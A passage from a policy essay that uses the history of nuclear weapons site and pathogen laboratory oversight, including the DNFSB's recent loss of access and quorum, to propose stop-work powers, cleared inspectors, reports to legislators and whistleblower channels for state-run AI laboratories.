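US nuclear weapons sites are a closer parallel to a secret AI laboratory. Offenhauer (2009), in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, traces their safety rules to the Manhattan Project, which set its own rules while building the first atomic bombs in the 1940s. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and told it both to produce weapons and to regulate the dangers of producing them. In the 1970s civilian power stations got a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the weapons sites went to what became the Department of Energy and continued to regulate their own nuclear safety.

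The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 gives a rough comparison of the two systems. Afterward, the civilian regulator put inspectors at every licensed site and demanded better training for operators, and the industry founded an institute to share lessons from accidents and near misses. Much less changed at the weapons sites. An official review in 1981 found that the department lagged behind the commercial industry in its rules for choosing and training reactor operators. The comparison is imperfect because the accident happened at a civilian plant and public anger fell mostly on that side. The government was also increasing weapons production at the time, and managers put off maintenance to meet the demand.

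The sites had serious problems by then. From 1979 to 1986, four reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina ran at power levels well above what their emergency cooling could have handled in an accident. At Fernald in Ohio, more than 230 tons of radioactive material leaked into a river valley over three decades. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee released 2.4 million pounds of mercury, and the department argued in court that hazardous-waste law did not apply there. It lost in 1984, but the judge waived damages, partly because of the plant's defence work.

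The department had advice on safety. In the late 1950s a committee of experts called containment domes essential for a reactor at Hanford in Washington state, but the reactor never got one. A 1966 report that called for major safety reforms stayed secret for 21 years. In 1985 a review for the energy secretary found that people saw the department's own safety offices as "having no clout". This fits contingency theory's prediction that safety staff cannot stop a project their owner wants.

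After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Congress considered several kinds of outside oversight. One bill would have put the weapons sites under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did not want the job. Another would have created an administrator with the power to suspend operations. Defence officials feared that strict safety orders could amount to "unilateral disarmament". Their best example was tritium, a gas that warheads need. Only Savannah River could make it, and half of any stock decays in about 12 years.

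That was a good argument against closing the reactors indefinitely but a poor one against a short stop. The share of the tritium that decays in a month is

1 − 2^(−1/144) ≈ 0.5%.

### The board that could only advise

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The president nominates its five expert members and the Senate confirms them. The Board can inspect sites, demand documents, hold public hearings and make formal recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer but may reject. It cannot fine anyone or stop work.

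For a long time this seemed to be enough. According to Offenhauer, energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in the Board's first two decades and drew up plans to carry them out. That record is less impressive than it sounds, because accepting a recommendation doesn't mean completing the work, and the Library of Congress wrote this history under an agreement with the Board. Weapons production also ended in 1992, soon after the Board opened, so the Board seldom had to compete with an urgent demand for new warheads.

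That demand has returned. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), from a group that campaigns on nuclear weapons, links the department's efforts to increase production to weaker outside checks. The Board's position changed quickly. In July 2025 Summers (2025), then its acting chairman, told Congress that the department had not denied any of the Board's written requests for information in the previous six months. He left when his term ended in October, and Patricia Lee became the only remaining member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The Board's inspector general, DNFSB OIG (2025), warned that the Board could not exercise its full authority without a quorum.

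The law entitles the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to "prompt and unfettered access", according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. But in April, Lee (2026) complained that the Department of Energy had provided only one of five items the Board had raised in January. By July the department was refusing requests outright. In its report to Congress that month, the Board attributed some of the refusals to a March memorandum from senior department officials (DNFSB, 2026). *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) lists schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases among the things the Board could not see.

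The department has also been changing its internal rules. In August 2026 it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives for its national laboratories and other sites and cancelled four more. The department describes this as a shift from following procedures to being accountable for results. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the department's inspector general to investigate. The signatories worry that the changes eliminate standard reporting of accidents and injuries, and want to know how much contractors influenced the new rules.

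Holding organizations accountable for results can be sensible, as the FAA's flexible rules for small aircraft operators suggest. But it requires reliable data on results, so dropping standard accident reports at the same time would undermine it. Federal supervisors are also scarce. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that staff cuts had reduced oversight of nuclear material security (Newhouse, 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*).

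None of these accounts links the recent changes to an accident. But they show that a government can disable an advisory board without abolishing it, by leaving seats empty and withholding documents, and the Board could do little about this except complain to Congress.

### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs laboratories that study dangerous germs. Together with the Department of Agriculture, it also regulates such laboratories, including those run by other government agencies.

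In June 2014 workers at a CDC laboratory treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical to kill them. They checked for growth after 24 hours, saw none, and sent samples to colleagues in laboratories that were not equipped for live anthrax. About a week later someone noticed bacteria growing on the plates left behind. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, though nobody fell ill.

The following month CDC's leaders learned that the agency's influenza laboratory had earlier sent out a sample of a fairly mild bird flu contaminated with the much deadlier H5N1 strain. The report reached senior managers about six weeks after the contamination was discovered. The agency temporarily closed both laboratories and halted shipments from its high-security ones.

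The two regulators had already tried to reduce the conflict of interest by having the Department of Agriculture lead inspections of CDC's laboratories. In 2017 GAO still found that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. Having another department inspect is clearly better than self-inspection, but both agencies had their own laboratories and might not want to set a harsh precedent.

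Even so, the programme could be strict with a military laboratory. The US Army studies Ebola and other deadly diseases at a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. A flood in 2018 damaged the steam plant that sterilized the laboratory's waste water, and the Army replaced it with a chemical system. CDC inspectors found problems with the new system and with how staff followed safety procedures. In July 2019 CDC ordered the laboratory to stop its work on the most tightly regulated germs. It allowed a partial restart that November and full operations the next spring. CDC withheld some details of its decision, citing national security.

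A civilian agency stopped a military laboratory for months without having to publish the laboratory's secrets, which makes the case a useful precedent for AI. Stopping it was probably easier because the Army was not rushing to finish a weapon. Nobody knows whether the stop prevented an outbreak, and there is no comparison group of similar laboratories without an outside regulator.

Still, neither the nuclear nor the pathogen record supports leaving state labs to inspect themselves. The evidence for having an outside regulator is stronger than the evidence for how it should be designed. Several duties that suit private developers would also need to change for state labs.

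### Replacing fines with a power to stop work

A fine on a federal laboratory mostly moves public money from one account to another. If the government replaces a share r of a fine F, the laboratory loses

(1 − r) × F.

A favoured laboratory might get all of it back, so that r is 1 and the fine costs it nothing. If r is 0, the laboratory loses the money, but it may respond by cutting its safety staff. Konisky and Teodoro add that a regulator cannot credibly threaten to close an essential public body, as it might threaten to close a company. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the Navy.

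The law can also prevent a regulator from fining a state laboratory. Ohio tried to fine the Department of Energy for past pollution at Fernald, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that Congress had not clearly agreed to let states impose such fines. Later that year, Congress changed the law to allow them for hazardous waste violations. Fines still make some sense when a private contractor runs the laboratory, because the government can deduct them from the contractor's fee.

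A power to stop work is a better substitute when the government runs the laboratory. A separate agency could, for example, halt a training run, a risky test or a deployment for 14 days if it found a serious danger. The head of government could overrule the agency, but only by giving written reasons and sending a copy to the legislature.

The presidential override addresses the fear of unilateral disarmament, since no inspector could block a project the president considered vital. A president who does not care about safety could sign an override every time, but would at least have to take responsibility for each one.

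Delay may do more harm in AI than it did for tritium. If a rival is four months behind, a 14-day stop uses up more than a tenth of the lead. The agency should therefore need evidence of a specific danger to order a stop, and should have to lift the order once the laboratory has dealt with the danger.

### Replacing publication with reports to the legislature

A state lab that publishes its weights has little reason to keep its safety tests secret, because anyone can download the model and repeat many of them. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Technology Innovation Institute could therefore publish the same information as a private open-weight developer, except for details that would help an attacker. Only models that a government keeps secret need a substitute for public disclosure.

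For classified projects, a state laboratory could send its full risk assessments and incident reports to a committee of legislators with security clearance, including members of the opposition. The public could get an annual count of models above a capability limit, serious incidents, orders to stop work, and overrides of those orders. Even a count might reveal something about a small programme, so the committee could delay its release.

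The report should also list every document that the laboratory refused to give its inspectors. The law already requires the DNFSB to report the energy secretary's refusals to Congress every six months, and these reports are largely how outsiders learned about the dispute in 2026. But a report achieves little unless the legislature acts on it.

This substitute depends on a legislature that can challenge the government, which China does not have. An inspection agency under a different ministry could still help, though it would answer to the same Communist Party leadership. Foreign governments can test Chinese models once the weights are public, but they can check a secret military model only if China agrees to it.

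### Inspectors with clearance

Private auditors usually cannot enter a classified laboratory, and a laboratory that chooses and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a company that does so. Inspectors should therefore have security clearance and work for an agency outside the ministry that owns the laboratory.

When Congress was designing the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, GAO recommended that it have five features: independence, technical expertise, the ability to conduct reviews as needed, authority to make the Department of Energy respond, and public access to its findings. For secret models, the findings would have to go to the legislative committee instead of the public. The other four features apply to AI quite easily, although technical expertise will be expensive when companies are competing for the same people.

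The Board's recent troubles suggest two additions. Members could stay in office until they are replaced, so that a president could not remove the quorum by failing to nominate anyone. And because the Department of Energy now faces few consequences for refusing to hand over documents, a hazardous activity could stop automatically if a laboratory withheld a document about it for 30 days, unless the head of government intervened.

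Laboratories can also check each other. The two main US nuclear design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, have long reviewed each other's weapons work. This helps with the shortage of experts, and rivals may be eager to find mistakes. However, both laboratories belong to the same department, so their reviews would be a poor substitute for an outside agency if the department wanted to hurry.

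### A safe route for whistleblowers

Bommasani and colleagues treat whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to learn what an AI developer is doing. At a private company, a worried engineer can often go to a regulator and, as a last resort, to a newspaper. An engineer at a state laboratory who tells a newspaper about a classified model may be committing a crime.

US intelligence agencies have an alternative in which staff can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible. Congress received it only after a public dispute.

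A better route for AI would let the inspector general send a credible complaint straight to the cleared committee, without asking the laboratory or its ministry. It would also have to deal with retaliation through security clearances. A manager who can get an engineer's clearance withdrawn can punish her without firing her, because she can no longer do her job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court sharply limited outside review of clearance decisions. Later rules forbid this retaliation, but they rely mostly on review within the executive branch. The inspection agency could have the power to restore a clearance, or at least to keep the engineer on full pay while it investigates.

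Private companies also need these substitutes when they do classified work. An Anthropic engineer on a secret Pentagon project cannot speak freely about it, even though Anthropic is privately owned. A government laboratory that publishes everything needs them less. The rules on publication and whistleblowing should therefore depend on whether the project is secret, while the independence of the inspectors should depend on who controls the laboratory.
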